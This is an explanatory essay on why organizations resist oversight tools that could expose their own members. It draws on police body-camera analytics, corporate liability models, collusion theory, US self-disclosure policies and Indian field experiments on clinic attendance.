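# Why organizations resist oversight tools that would expose their own members

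## What it means for an organization to resist oversight of its own people

Organizations check on their own people with audits, monitoring software, internal studies, complaint lines and outside inspectors. Sometimes they refuse these checks, or stop them once results come in. In 2021 the police chief of Vallejo, California, hired Truleo, a company whose software transcribes the audio from officers' body cameras and flags possible misconduct for a supervisor to review. In late October 2022 Truleo wrote to the deputy chief, Jason Ta, that there were flagged incidents no supervisor had reviewed. Ta answered that he would check soon. Within a week he was interim chief, and a month later he cancelled the contract, according to records described in Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023).

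It is less clear why he canceled the software, and the city never gave the newspaper a reason. A Truleo employee told a local lawyer that the flags had caused pushback inside the department. But the police union had opposed the software from the start, arguing that the city should have consulted it first. So the cancellation might have been a cover-up, the result of a labor dispute, or some of each.

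An *oversight tool* here is any system or procedure that produces findings about how people in an organization behave. Examples include audits, studies, reporting channels, outside evaluations and software like Truleo's. An *insider* is any member of the organization whom a finding could implicate, from front-line staff to the chief executive.

Resistance comes in three degrees. An organization *declines* a tool when it turns the tool down before building, buying or testing it. It *shelves* a tool when it stops using the tool after that point, or lets it run and does nothing with the results. Vallejo did both, first leaving flags unreviewed and then cancelling the tool. An organization *waters down* a tool when it keeps the tool but narrows its scope, changes its threshold, reduces its independence or limits publication, so that the tool finds or reveals less. Keeping findings secret is one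 way to do this, and Truleo's co-founder told the news organization ProPublica that the vast majority of police departments using the software will not make its findings public.

Some cases are hard to classify. ProPublica also reported that Philadelphia's police department bars supervisors from disciplining officers on the basis of spot checks of video. This is a *use limit*, a binding rule on what anyone may do with a finding. It might severely weaken the tool, but officers might not accept the tool without it. "Resist" therefore implies no blame here, since an organization can have good reasons for any of these moves.

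### Who wants the finding and who decides

A police department has no single interest, so it is imprecise to say that "the department" cancelled the software. The public that pays for the police presumably wants to know which officers behave badly. But the chief who decides whether to buy the software needs those same officers to follow orders and has to get along with their union. The Vallejo officers' union held a vote of no confidence in the chief who brought in Truleo, and he lost overwhelmingly.

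Companies have the same split between owners and managers. In 2017 the law professors Arlen and Kahan named it "policing agency costs" in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*: senior managers gain personally from weak policing of misconduct even though the company would be better off with strong policing. In one of their examples, a finance chief and a compliance chief will both retire soon, and their bonuses depend on revenue this year and next. The company is expanding into a territory where bribes win contracts, and weak compliance will let the bribes through. The expected penalties exceed the profit from the bribes, so the company will lose in the long run, but by then both managers will have collected their bonuses and left.

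If that is right, heavier fines on the company may do little, because the people who choose the weak compliance program don't pay them. Arlen and Kahan propose that prosecutors instead impose precise duties on named managers, or move authority over policing to people who gain less from neglecting it, such as outside directors or an external monitor.

Owners do not always want misconduct exposed either. *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that misconduct can be profitable for the whole firm where enforcement is weak. Internal governance may then push managers toward it. Firms can adjust managers' pay in ways that undo the deterrent effect of penalties, and insurance can shield leaders from the consequences. A manager who declines an audit in such a firm is doing what the owners would want, so giving the decision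 to the owners' representatives would not help much.

### Three explanations

**Legal and reputational cost.** A finding can hurt the organization whether or not anyone inside is protecting himself. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is the cleanest example. Since July 2023 the law, Local Law 144, has required employers that use certain hiring software to pay for a yearly independent audit of race and gender bias and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), *Null Compliance* (2024)

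In an early study of the law, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would and found 18 audit reports.

Employers may avoid posting audits because the results can be used against them in court. The city's law sets no pass mark, but under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, regulators may presume a problem if one group's selection rate falls below 80 percent of the most-selected group's rate. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 complies with the city's law but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Ignoring the law costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that a state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", so the actual cost of ignoring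 the law is probably lower still. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer could make that decision on a lawyer's advice, even if no executive had done anything wrong.

**Self-protection** occurs when the people in control block a finding because it would expose them or people they depend on. In 2011 Michael Woodford, the chief executive of the Japanese camera maker Olympus, questioned suspicious payments in the company's acquisitions. The board dismissed him "without any investigation", according to the company's own inquiry, quoted in GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan's governance*. The stated reason was a difference over "management direction and method", according to Channel 4 News' *Ex-Olympus CEO's concern over improper payments*. The inquiry then found that a group of top executives had organized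 a scheme to hide $1.5 billion of investment losses, as the Jamaica Observer's *Probe finds elaborate cover-up* (2011) reported. It also found that the company had favored those who shared the secret.

People can resist oversight to protect themselves even when they have committed no crime. In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Campbell (1969) observed that officials usually promote a reform as though it were certain to work, so an honest evaluation can only embarrass them. "There is safety under the cloak of ignorance," he wrote. He expected officials to sabotage any measurement system that threatened them personally, and proposed that researchers evaluate policies rather than individual administrators. He admitted that he was relying on recurrent anecdotes, and he had no count of cases.

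An organization's objection to an oversight tool can be sound, because some tools do more harm than good. They may invade privacy, raise false alarms, cost too much, override staff's bargaining rights, or accumulate sensitive records that could be stolen. They can also destroy trust. *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation* (de Rochambeau, 2017) describes an experiment on trust that offered Liberian trucking companies free GPS trackers for randomly selected trucks from a sample of 150. Drivers with trackers finished their routes 58 percent faster, with no more accidents and no higher maintenance costs. Yet managers declined the trackers for 35 percent of the selected trucks.

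Managers seem to have been right to put trackers mostly on their weaker drivers, who improved the most. Drivers who had already worked hard gained little or no speed. Once tracked, they broke more of the company's rules, took worse care of their trucks and reported worse relations with their managers. De Rochambeau attributes this to the fact that a tracked driver can no longer show that he works hard without being watched.

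Managers also tended to track drivers they got on badly with, typically people from another county, and county plays a role in Liberia similar to that of ethnic group. This looks a bit like favoritism, but favoritism alone wouldn't explain why tracking backfired on the good drivers, so the managers' judgment probably explains most of their choices. The measurements rest on interviews with drivers and managers, since trucks without trackers produced no GPS data to compare.

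### Four tests

A manager with something to hide will usually offer a sound objection, and may believe it. In *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work*, Essén and Alvesson (2026) studied a university that dismissed recurrent warnings over a long period. They argue that people who ignore a problem for that long must keep justifying it to themselves as well as to others. Sincerity is therefore a poor guide to whether an organization is resisting oversight, and it makes more sense to look at what the organization did.

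The easiest thing to check is whether the organization dropped the tool after it produced findings. Vallejo did, which is suspicious. However, the union's lawyers had sent a cease-and-desist notice in January 2022, months before the email about unreviewed flags, so the new chief may simply have granted an old demand. A department that cancelled after a trial period because half the flags were false alarms would also have the same timeline. An organization can also pass this check and still resist oversight, because officials like those Campbell describes avoid the evaluation in the first place, so there are never any findings.

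Another test is whether leaders accept tools that monitor their subordinates but refuse ones that monitor themselves. If so, their objections about privacy or trust look selective. Arlen and Kahan's analysis predicts this pattern, since managers who would fight a takeover bid to save their own jobs may have no reluctance about a compliance program for the people below them. But leaders handle legal advice and unannounced deals, so a tool that is harmless on a loading dock might do damage in a boardroom. The test also misses leaders who shield their subordinates, as could have happened in Vallejo, where Truleo's software monitored the officers on whom the chief depended.

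Adding safeguards comes closer to an experiment, because an organization with a sound objection should drop it once a safeguard addresses it. In New York the obvious safeguard would be a safe harbor, a promise from federal regulators not to use a posted audit against the employer that posted it. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered one. If employers started posting audits once they had that protection, legal risk would be the likely explanation for their earlier refusal. If they still refused, they would have some other reason.

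A safeguard can satisfy people by disabling the tool. Philadelphia's police union pushed for the ban on discipline from spot checks, and Hans Menos, the former head of the city's civilian oversight body, called the restriction "worse than not even requiring them to use it". If people drop their objection once the tool is disabled, they may have been protecting themselves all along. But staff may also keep objecting to a well-designed safeguard because they don't trust management to honor it.

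The last test is whether the people whom a finding could expose made the decision themselves. At Olympus, at least some of the top executives did. In Liberia, they mostly did not, because the trackers monitored the drivers and the managers decided. In Vallejo, Ta had overseen the software and then cancelled it, but the records don't show that it had flagged him. This test establishes a motive and an opportunity, but innocent people often have both, because the people who understand the work well enough to judge a tool are frequently the people it would monitor.

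The safeguard test seems the most informative of the four because it can change what happens next, while the other three only help interpret what has already happened. Organizations also run it least often.

### The cases that stay hidden

We can analyze only the refusals we know about, and most refusals have no witness who comes forward. The Vallejo case came to light because a vendor's employee sent messages to a lawyer and reporters obtained records. The Olympus case came to light because the company fired a chief executive who was willing to talk.

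For fraud, a neighboring problem, there is an estimate of how much stays hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, and its former clients suddenly faced new auditors, suspicious journalists and short sellers hunting for the next Enron. Suppose that Andersen's clients had cheated about as often as everyone else before the collapse, which the authors checked as well as they could. Then any extra fraud that surfaced among them measures what ordinary scrutiny misses:

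$$\text{chance of detection} \le \frac{\text{rate of fraud revealed at other firms}}{\text{rate of fraud revealed at former Andersen clients}}$$

The ratio was about one third, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. This is an upper limit because even the extra scrutiny will have missed some fraud. It is also a rough figure because it is based on alleged fraud, mostly from lawsuits that companies settled. Audits that managers quietly declined probably come to light no more often than fraud does, since fraud leaves false accounts that somebody can find and a declined audit leaves almost no evidence.

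The missing cases also differ from the known ones. Shelving a tool leaves contracts and emails, so it will be overrepresented compared with declining one. People leak when they think something is wrong, and courts hear disputes, so bad faith will be overrepresented compared with sensible refusals that nobody reported. The New York audits show the same bias in what organizations choose to publish. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports fell below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. An employer with no posted audit may have hidden a bad one, or may not use such software. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

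A list of scandals can't show what share of refusals are self-protective. The Liberian experiment is more informative about its own small setting, because de Rochambeau picked the trucks first and then recorded every refusal, including the unremarkable ones.

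## Why finding wrongdoing can cost an organization more than missing it

In the United States, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when they broke company rules or ignored direct instructions. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that this rule, usually defended as giving companies a reason to monitor their staff, can discourage them from doing so. Monitoring deters some offenses, which saves the company money, but it also produces evidence of the remaining offenses that prosecutors can use against the company. If the added liability costs more than deterrence saves, a company that only wants to minimize its costs will prefer not to monitor.

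This is the legal-cost explanation again, in a form precise enough to calculate with.

### The model

The company's expected penalty is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{expected penalty} = \text{offenses} \times \text{chance of detection} \times \text{fine}$$

Suppose that employees commit 100 offenses a year, the authorities detect one in ten, and the fine is $50,000 per offense. The company expects to pay 100 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $500,000 a year in fines. A vendor then offers it free monitoring software that would cut offenses to 60 but leave records that raise the detection rate to three in ten. Its expected fines would rise to 60 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $900,000. So the company turns down the software, even though using it would prevent 40 offenses a year.

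Raising the fine gives the company more reason to refuse the software. At a fine of 100, the company expects to pay 1,000 without the software and 1,800 with it, so adopting it would add 800 in expected fines, double the previous amount. Raising the fine multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger. The software reduces the company's expected fines only if offenses fall by a bigger factor than detection rises. A tool that triples the chance of detection has to eliminate more than two thirds of offenses before the company wants it.

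Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) gives an example with the same structure. Monitoring reduces the number of offenders from five to three but raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, so the expected penalty rises by half, whatever the fine. The numbers are invented, like those above, so the examples show that refusing oversight can save an organization money, but not how often it does.

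A company can sometimes monitor its staff and keep quiet about what it finds, but it risks the findings getting out. Prosecutors who suspect something can subpoena a company's records, and US law gives companies no right to withhold them on grounds of self-incrimination. Some statutes also provide payments to employees who come forward. Arlen and Kraakman cite the investment firm Princeton Newport, whose own trading records led the government to suspect an employee. The government later obtained evidence against the firm itself from its documents and from recordings of its traders' phone calls. The argument requires only some risk of exposure, which doesn't have to be very large when the company would otherwise have a nine in ten chance of getting away with each offense.

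Only tools that detect wrongdoing create this problem. A lock on a drug warehouse prevents theft without producing evidence that anyone stole, so a company facing fixed fines has a good reason to buy a lock but may have a reason to refuse a camera. The problem also disappears if the authorities would discover the offense anyway, because monitoring then doesn't raise the chance of detection. The argument is therefore strongest for well-hidden offenses, which are also the ones where the public most needs the company's help.

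### Announcing a tool and not using it

The company does best if employees believe the software is running when it is switched off. Suppose the company announces the software, and employees believe it and behave better, so that offenses fall to 60. If the company runs the software, it expects to pay 900, as before. If it leaves the software off, detection stays at 0.1 and the expected payment is only 60 × 0.1 × 50 = 300.

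Employees can work this out too, and then the announcement stops deterring them. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem and illustrate it with brokerages that record their brokers' calls. A broker often can't tell whether the firm is recording a particular call, and even if he knows it is, he may doubt anyone will ever listen.

This might explain why some organizations shelve these tools. An organization can get much of the public credit for a tool when it announces the purchase, while the legal risk comes from reading the results. Vallejo's unreviewed flags fit that pattern, but they would also fit if the supervisors had simply been busy. A company can sometimes make its threat believable by building a reputation for following through or by hiring outsiders to do the monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman are doubtful about using outsiders, because the company can withhold information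 from them or quietly agree with them to keep the monitoring lax.

### Two remedies

One remedy is a *penalty reduction*, a lower sanction for an organization that looks for violations, reports them and corrects them. In the example, the company will accept the free software if

$$60 \times 0.3 \times F < 500$$

which means a fine *F* below about 27.8, instead of 50. That is the most generous case. If the software costs 100 a year to run, the fine has to be below about 22.2. It must fall further if the offenses were profitable, because the company also loses the income from the 40 that the software prevents.

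A company's expected fines should equal the harm its employees do. Suppose that each offense does 5 of harm, and that monitoring raises the chance of detection from 10% to 30% and cuts the number of offenses from 100 to 60. Without monitoring, a fine of 50 for each detected offense makes the company pay for exactly that harm. With monitoring, the fine that achieves this is 5 / 0.3, or about 16.7. The company then expects to pay 300 rather than 500, and the 200 it saves equals the harm from the 40 offenses prevented. It will therefore spend up to 200 on monitoring, which is what the monitoring is worth to everyone else. A fine of 27.7 would get the company to accept a free tool but almost nothing that costs money.

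This gives up severity in the individual case, because prosecutors accept a third of the normal fine for an offense they can prove. That's hard to defend to a victim, even though the company's average penalty per offense committed hasn't fallen. Somebody also has to judge whether the company really monitored, and most of the trouble with penalty reductions comes from that judgment.

The other remedy is a use limit, which keeps the fine at 50 but bars the authorities from using the company's findings against it. The company's probability of detection stays at 0.1, so it expects to pay 60 × 0.1 × 50 = 300, on paper the same as with the fine of 16.7.

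They are not equivalent for anyone else, because the ban stops the authorities from using evidence. With the ban, they punish the company for only six of the 60 offenses, instead of the 18 they would punish if they could use the findings. If the ban protects only the company, the authorities can still prosecute the employees, who therefore still have a reason to obey the law. Arlen and Kraakman find this attractive in theory, but say it "strains credulity" that a company would hand over its own staff and trust the authorities to ignore what they had learned about the company.

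A ban that also covers employees is easier to believe in but may defeat the purpose. Offenses fell from 100 to 60 because employees feared getting caught. Without that fear, the number may rise again, although the company can still fire people. Such a ban makes more sense where most findings concern honest mistakes, as with the immunity that airlines give pilots.

Neither remedy protects a company's reputation. Customers and investors who learn of an offense can punish the company, and they don't have to be more lenient if it disclosed the offense itself. When a finding involves no illegal conduct, as with those Meta might have expected from the research it halted on harm to its users, most of the damage to the company may be to its reputation.

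### Why the default fine has to be high

Arlen and Kraakman combine the two approaches to liability in what they call a composite regime. Every company faces a high default fine. A company that monitors, investigates and reports as it should pays a lower but still substantial fine, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection.

The default fine is high because monitoring and reporting are separate decisions. If a company has already found an offense and its records give the authorities a 0.3 chance of finding out anyway, silence costs it 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, while reporting costs it the reduced fine for certain. If that fine is 20, below the 27.8 that made monitoring worthwhile, the company will monitor but not report. The authorities could cut the reduced fine below 15, or they could raise the default fine to 100, so that silence costs 30 on average and reporting is cheaper.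 The higher default also makes it more expensive not to monitor. Raising fines can work when the increase falls only on companies that don't monitor or don't report, although it backfires when everyone pays the same fine.

Arlen and Kraakman keep the reduced fine well above zero so that a company still has a financial reason to avoid lines of business in which its staff will predictably break the law. If proper monitoring removed all liability, the company would lose that reason, because others would bear the harm from any violations the monitoring failed to prevent.

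The analysis mostly treats the company as a single profit-maximizing actor. It relies on separate incentives aimed at individuals to address conflicts between the company's interests and those of the people who run it.

### Collusion

The standard model of that division comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which considers an organization with three levels. A principal, such as an owner, wants to know how an agent behaves but cannot observe it, while a supervisor can. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the agent and then chooses whether to pass it on. The danger is *collusion*, an often unspoken understanding in which the supervisor suppresses a finding in return for some benefit. Tirole argues that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information that travels up the hierarchy.

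A supervisor has no reason to collude with an agent if the supervisor gains at least as much from reporting as from the largest bribe the agent would offer. Suppose exposure would leave the agent worse off by 100. The agent will then give up anything worth less than 100 to avoid it. Bribes inside organizations are rarely cash. They are more often favors, such as help with a project, a recommendation or silence about the supervisor's own misconduct, and these are worth less to the supervisor than what the agent gives up. If the supervisor receives 80 percent of that value, the agent's best offer is worth 80 to the supervisor. A gain of at least 80 from reporting is therefore enough to prevent collusion.

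The principal can also lower the reward it has to offer. If the agent loses 50 instead of 100 when exposed, a reward of 40 is enough, which is one reason to make punishments milder. The principal can also lower the required reward by making favors harder to exchange, for example by rotating supervisors before they form friendships and owe favors.

This reasoning assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. When a supervisor's word is the only evidence, a reward of 80 for each report also encourages accusing innocent people. Recordings and transaction logs are valuable partly because they make rewards for reporting less dangerous.

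Collusion can also start before any monitoring takes place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to the case in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. They show that the principal can sometimes ignore this possibility, when monitoring is cheap and likely to find something. That is mildly encouraging for oversight software, which tends to be cheap per finding. But this kind of collusion seems harder to prove than suppression, because a supervisor who never looked has no findings to conceal.

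### When the finding is about the boss

If the evidence concerns the supervisor's own superior, the model still works, but nearly every number in it changes in a way that favors leaving the wrongdoing unexposed.

The superior can buy silence at the organization's expense. An ordinary agent has to give up something of his own, which is why 100 was the limit, but a division head who arranges a promotion worth 150 to the supervisor gives up almost nothing. If he can also threaten to have the supervisor fired, which would lose the supervisor 200, then before any reward, keeping quiet is worth 350 more than reporting. A reward of 80 is far too small to offset that, and the division head may even be the person who approves it.

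So the report has to go to someone the superior doesn't control, and the reward or protection has to come from there too. A board can fill this role if the exposed person doesn't dominate it, though the Olympus board provided no such protection. If that person does dominate the board, the reward or protection has to come from outside the organization, for example from the government, as with whistleblower rewards in finance.

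Reducing the company's penalty doesn't help when an executive is implicated, and could conceivably hurt. It saves the shareholders money but doesn't shorten the executive's prison sentence. If prosecutors offer the company leniency in order to reach the individuals responsible, disclosure becomes more attractive to the owners but no less frightening to the executive. Whether the company comes forward will depend on whether the owners or the executive makes the decision.

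Corporate liability rules can make this problem worse. According to ProMarket's account of later research by Arlen and the law professor Lewis Kornhauser, many jurisdictions hold a company liable only for crimes by its board or senior managers. Under such a rule, findings about a director can lead to much larger fines than findings about a sales clerk. Even a company that served its shareholders faithfully would then have a financial reason to monitor the clerk and not the director.

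### A test in environmental law

US environmental regulators have tried both remedies at once. In 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a penalty reduction usually called the Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, promptly discloses it and corrects it can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offense. If it found the violation some other way, it gets 75 percent off that part. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules, so violating and then confessing shouldn't be profitable. The agency also generally doesn't seek criminal charges against companies that disclose and correct violations under the policy.

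By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had adopted the use limit through some form of audit privilege, according to Arlen and Kraakman. The privilege prevents outsiders from obtaining a company's environmental audit to use in legal proceedings. Some states also gave immunity to companies that disclosed and corrected what they found. Arlen and Kraakman think the privilege is poorly designed because it shields the guilty employee along with the company. It also leaves detection low, so the fines on the few companies that the authorities catch independently have to be enormous, possibly more than those companies can pay.

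The best evidence concerns the EPA's policy. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) asked whether companies that report their own violations are really policing themselves or only appearing to. They compared facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that didn't, before and after the disclosures. Facilities that disclosed and committed to self-policing later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and regulators shifted enforcement resources away from them. Toffel and Short conclude that this shift seems to have been warranted.

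That supports penalty reductions, but there are two reasons for caution. First, companies chose whether to disclose. A plant that had just hired a conscientious manager might have disclosed and improved for that reason, and comparing it with a similar plant can't fully rule this out. Second, inspectors who visit less often will record fewer violations even if nothing has changed. The pollution results are more convincing on this point. In the 2008 version of the paper, Toffel and Short found that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. However, companies report their own toxic releases, so this isn't independent evidence either.

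The 2008 version also split the facilities by compliance history. There was strong evidence that pollution events fell and regulators eased off at facilities with clean records, but no evidence of either at those with more troubled records. So regulators don't seem to have been fooled into leaving bad plants alone, but the policy doesn't seem to have improved those plants, which is what one would most want from it.

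None of this tests Arlen's argument directly. A direct test would examine whether companies began to look for violations they had previously avoided finding, and a study of companies that disclosed provides little evidence about companies that still don't look. The pattern of use gives a partial answer. Large companies have been more likely than small ones to use the policy, and companies have used it more for breaches of reporting requirements, which are less damaging to admit, than for serious emissions.

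### The Justice Department's policy in 2026

Criminal enforcement has moved further in the same direction. On March 10, 2026, the US Department of Justice released its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy. It applies to all corporate criminal cases except antitrust and replaces the separate policies of the department's divisions and local US attorneys. The department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are certain aggravating circumstances.

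The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a declination with no penalties and no monitor, an outsider whom the company must let in to check its compliance. Aggravating circumstances include pervasive or egregious misconduct and previous offenses by the company. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute in such cases, but they don't have to.

The department has a second tier for what it calls near misses. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, these are cases in which the company cooperated and fixed the problem, but either aggravating factors called for a criminal resolution or the company's report didn't count as voluntary. Unless the aggravating factors are particularly egregious, the company still gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, no monitor, and a penalty 50 to 75 percent lower.

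The tier a company expects to land in can determine whether it reports. The company in the earlier example has found an offense and expects silence to cost it 15. A declination would cost it nothing, so it should report. A near miss with 75 percent off a fine of 50 would cost it 12.5, so reporting would still be slightly better than silence. With 50 percent off, it would pay 25 and do better to keep quiet. A company's lawyers therefore have to guess which tier it will land in before it confesses, and the policy will work better the more confidently they can guess. The department lists predictability among the policy's benefits.

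The top tier is too generous by Arlen and Kraakman's standards. They want even a company that does everything right to pay a substantial penalty, so that it bears the cost of the harm. Under the 2026 policy, it may pay no criminal penalty. The exception for repeat offenders reduces this problem, because a company can't count on avoiding penalties by confessing every year. Still, a company whose staff break the law profitably has less incentive to change how it does business than it would under their scheme.

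The policy covers companies but not individuals. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the incentives exist "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers." Arlen and Kraakman considered roughly this arrangement, which protects the company but not its employees, and thought companies would not believe it. In their version prosecutors promised to ignore evidence, but now they promise leniency. This promise is more credible because a company can check whether it got a declination, but can't really check whether prosecutors ignored evidence. Since employees can still be prosecuted, an executive with something to hide has a strong reason to oppose disclosure.

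Early signs suggest the approach is spreading. Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reported that Campus Eye Management, an optometry practice in New Jersey, became the first healthcare company to receive a declination under the new policy. In October the department and the Department of Health and Human Services launched a pilot for civil cases under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Appel (2026) reported in *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* that healthcare organizations that come forward may pay less than half the usual fines. These announcements and individual outcomes don't show whether more companies have started looking for wrongdoing.

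### Paper programs

One objection is that companies will spend as little as they can to qualify for the reduced penalty. They will write a code of conduct, make everyone click through an annual training course, appoint a compliance officer with no budget, and show the prosecutor the paperwork when something goes wrong.

The worry seems serious under this model. Suppose a fake program deters nobody and finds nothing, but earns the reduced fine of 16.7. The company expects to pay 100 × 0.1 × 16.7 = 167, compared with 300 under a genuine program, even one that costs nothing to run. If prosecutors can't tell the difference, the discount makes the company less likely to monitor properly and reduces what it pays for the original 100 offenses.

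If prosecutors see through a fake program with probability *q* and then charge the full fine of 50, the fake costs the company about 167 + 333*q*. It stops being the better choice once *q* exceeds 0.4. If genuine monitoring costs 100 a year, *q* has to exceed 0.7, which is a demanding standard. Raising the default fine from 50 to 100 again helps, lowering the two thresholds to 0.16 and 0.28. So part of the answer to paper programs is a very high fine for companies caught with one.

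Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will make mistakes, especially about monitoring that depends on human effort. A court can verify much more easily that a brokerage recorded its calls than that someone listened to them attentively. But they argue that even a badly specified duty to monitor will induce some monitoring, whereas a fixed fine may induce none. That seems right for companies that would otherwise not monitor at all, but it's less persuasive for those that would have monitored anyway and can now get away with less.

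A better reply is to reward companies for disclosing what they find, not for having a compliance program. Both the EPA's policy and the Justice Department's depend on disclosure of an actual violation, and a program that exists only on paper doesn't find any. This is a big improvement, because a company has little reason to report a violation it didn't commit. But a company can still disclose its trivial violations and hide the serious ones, and regulators who then inspect it less often would make the serious ones easier to hide.

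Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators monitored them heavily, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plausibly, a company that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, while regular inspection gives it a continuing reason to keep its word. The study is observational, and inspectors don't choose their targets at random, so the effect of surveillance could differ somewhat from the association.

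Facilities with poor compliance histories were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. Companies' incentives support that conclusion, because a company has little reason to confess unless it thinks someone might otherwise find out. An agency that funds its leniency program by cutting inspections makes silence less risky, so the reduced penalty it offers for confessing becomes less attractive.

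## Field experiments in India on clinic attendance and pollution audits

In four experiments in India, researchers randomly chose which clinics, schools or factories got a new oversight tool or audit rule, so the results did not depend on who volunteered for oversight, unlike those of the studies of self-policing in American industry. Apart from chance, the two groups should differ only in whether they got the tool or rule, so a later gap between them measures its effect. If the gap closes while the tool or rule is still in place, something has undone that effect. The researchers also checked the facts independently, so they could see where official records were false.

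### Nurses in Udaipur

In rural Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan, government nurses run small clinics that are supposed to open six days a week. A 2003 survey found the clinics closed 56 percent of the time, and the nurse was on duty nearby in only 12 percent of those cases. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) report what happened when Seva Mandir, a local charity, began recording the nurses' attendance for the government.

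Seva Mandir put tamper-resistant time-stamping machines in randomly chosen clinics, where the nurse had to stamp and sign a register three times a day. It monitored the nurse in 33 single-nurse clinics on Mondays, when the district required every nurse to be at her clinic, and left another 39 single-nurse clinics without a machine. In 16 of 28 two-nurse clinics, it monitored the second nurse three days a week.

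The charity had no power over pay. It sent its records to the health administration, which had announced the penalties. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and she would be suspended if it happened in a second month. Field officers made unannounced visits and took time-stamped photographs to check who came to work.

The program worked at first. From May to October 2006, officers found the nurse present on 59 percent of Mondays in the monitored single-nurse clinics and 30 percent in the others. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 percent in both groups. These numbers are rough because they come from only 265 visits. The second nurses' gains lasted longer but had also disappeared by the end. About 16 months after the program began, absence was above 60 percent with or without a machine.

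As nurses stopped coming, their absences in the official records did not rise, but the number of days with a broken machine did. So did the number of "exempt days", when a nurse was away on government business such as a meeting or an immunization drive. An exempt day counted as a day present. The nurse wrote her reason in the register, and her supervisors at a larger health center were supposed to verify it before deducting any pay.

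A few exemptions could cancel the whole penalty. A nurse who is monitored on four Mondays in a month and stays home on three has missed 75 percent of her monitored days and should lose three days' pay. If her supervisor accepts one absence as survey work, she has missed only two of the four days, and she loses nothing because the penalty applies only above half.

Nurses had broken the machines themselves. Some machines looked as if they had been thrown at a wall, and nurses had told Seva Mandir they would do this. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she met the charity's staff to have it fixed, so she could escape monitoring by avoiding the staff. In September 2007 Seva Mandir started requiring nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days, which may have closed the loophole.

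Exempt days were harder to deal with because they needed the supervisors' cooperation. Banerjee and colleagues asked the health administration for a list of them, but officials would not share one. The growth in exempt days came from surveys and immunization work, which nobody could check, while the number of official meetings hadn't gone up. It happened even on Mondays, when nurses were supposed to have no duties outside the clinic. Either supervisors were sending nurses on field trips knowing that they would go home, or nurses were inventing the trips and supervisors were letting them. The district's chief medical officer must have known about the increase, since Seva Mandir sent him graphs of it.

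The officials who undid the system had announced it themselves. The idea came from the head of the district, so they probably couldn't refuse it, but the nurses complained to them rather than to him. Cancelling the program openly would have been embarrassing, since it asked nurses to come to work only half the time. Exemptions let the officials obey every rule on paper, which also left the district head with no grounds to discipline anyone.

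This kind of watering down is very hard to see from outside, because the machines, registers and penalties in Udaipur all stayed in place, whereas Vallejo's cancelled contract left a record. It also resembles the collusion Tirole describes, with the supervisor benefiting by avoiding trouble.

The nurses could reasonably object to sitting all day in an empty clinic. Even while attendance was up, the clinics had on average fewer than one patient at a time, and the program had no measurable effect on that number. Many villagers distrusted the nurses because they suspected them of caring only about sterilizing people. These are reasons to change the job, but approving field trips that never took place leaves the job as it was.

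### Fingerprint readers in Karnataka

A monitoring tool might work better when a government designs it to enforce its own rules than it did in Udaipur, where the penalties were new and an outside charity ran the machines. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017), in *The devil is in the details*, studied such a case in the southern state of Karnataka. Doctors at the state's rural health centers were present only 36 percent of the time. In 2011 the state installed fingerprint readers in 140 centers, which the researchers had picked at random from 322. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital.

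Senior officials worried that people would resist the device if it seemed too focused on attendance, so they had it collect disease counts as well. They never used the counts for planning, and everyone still called the project "the Biometric Program."

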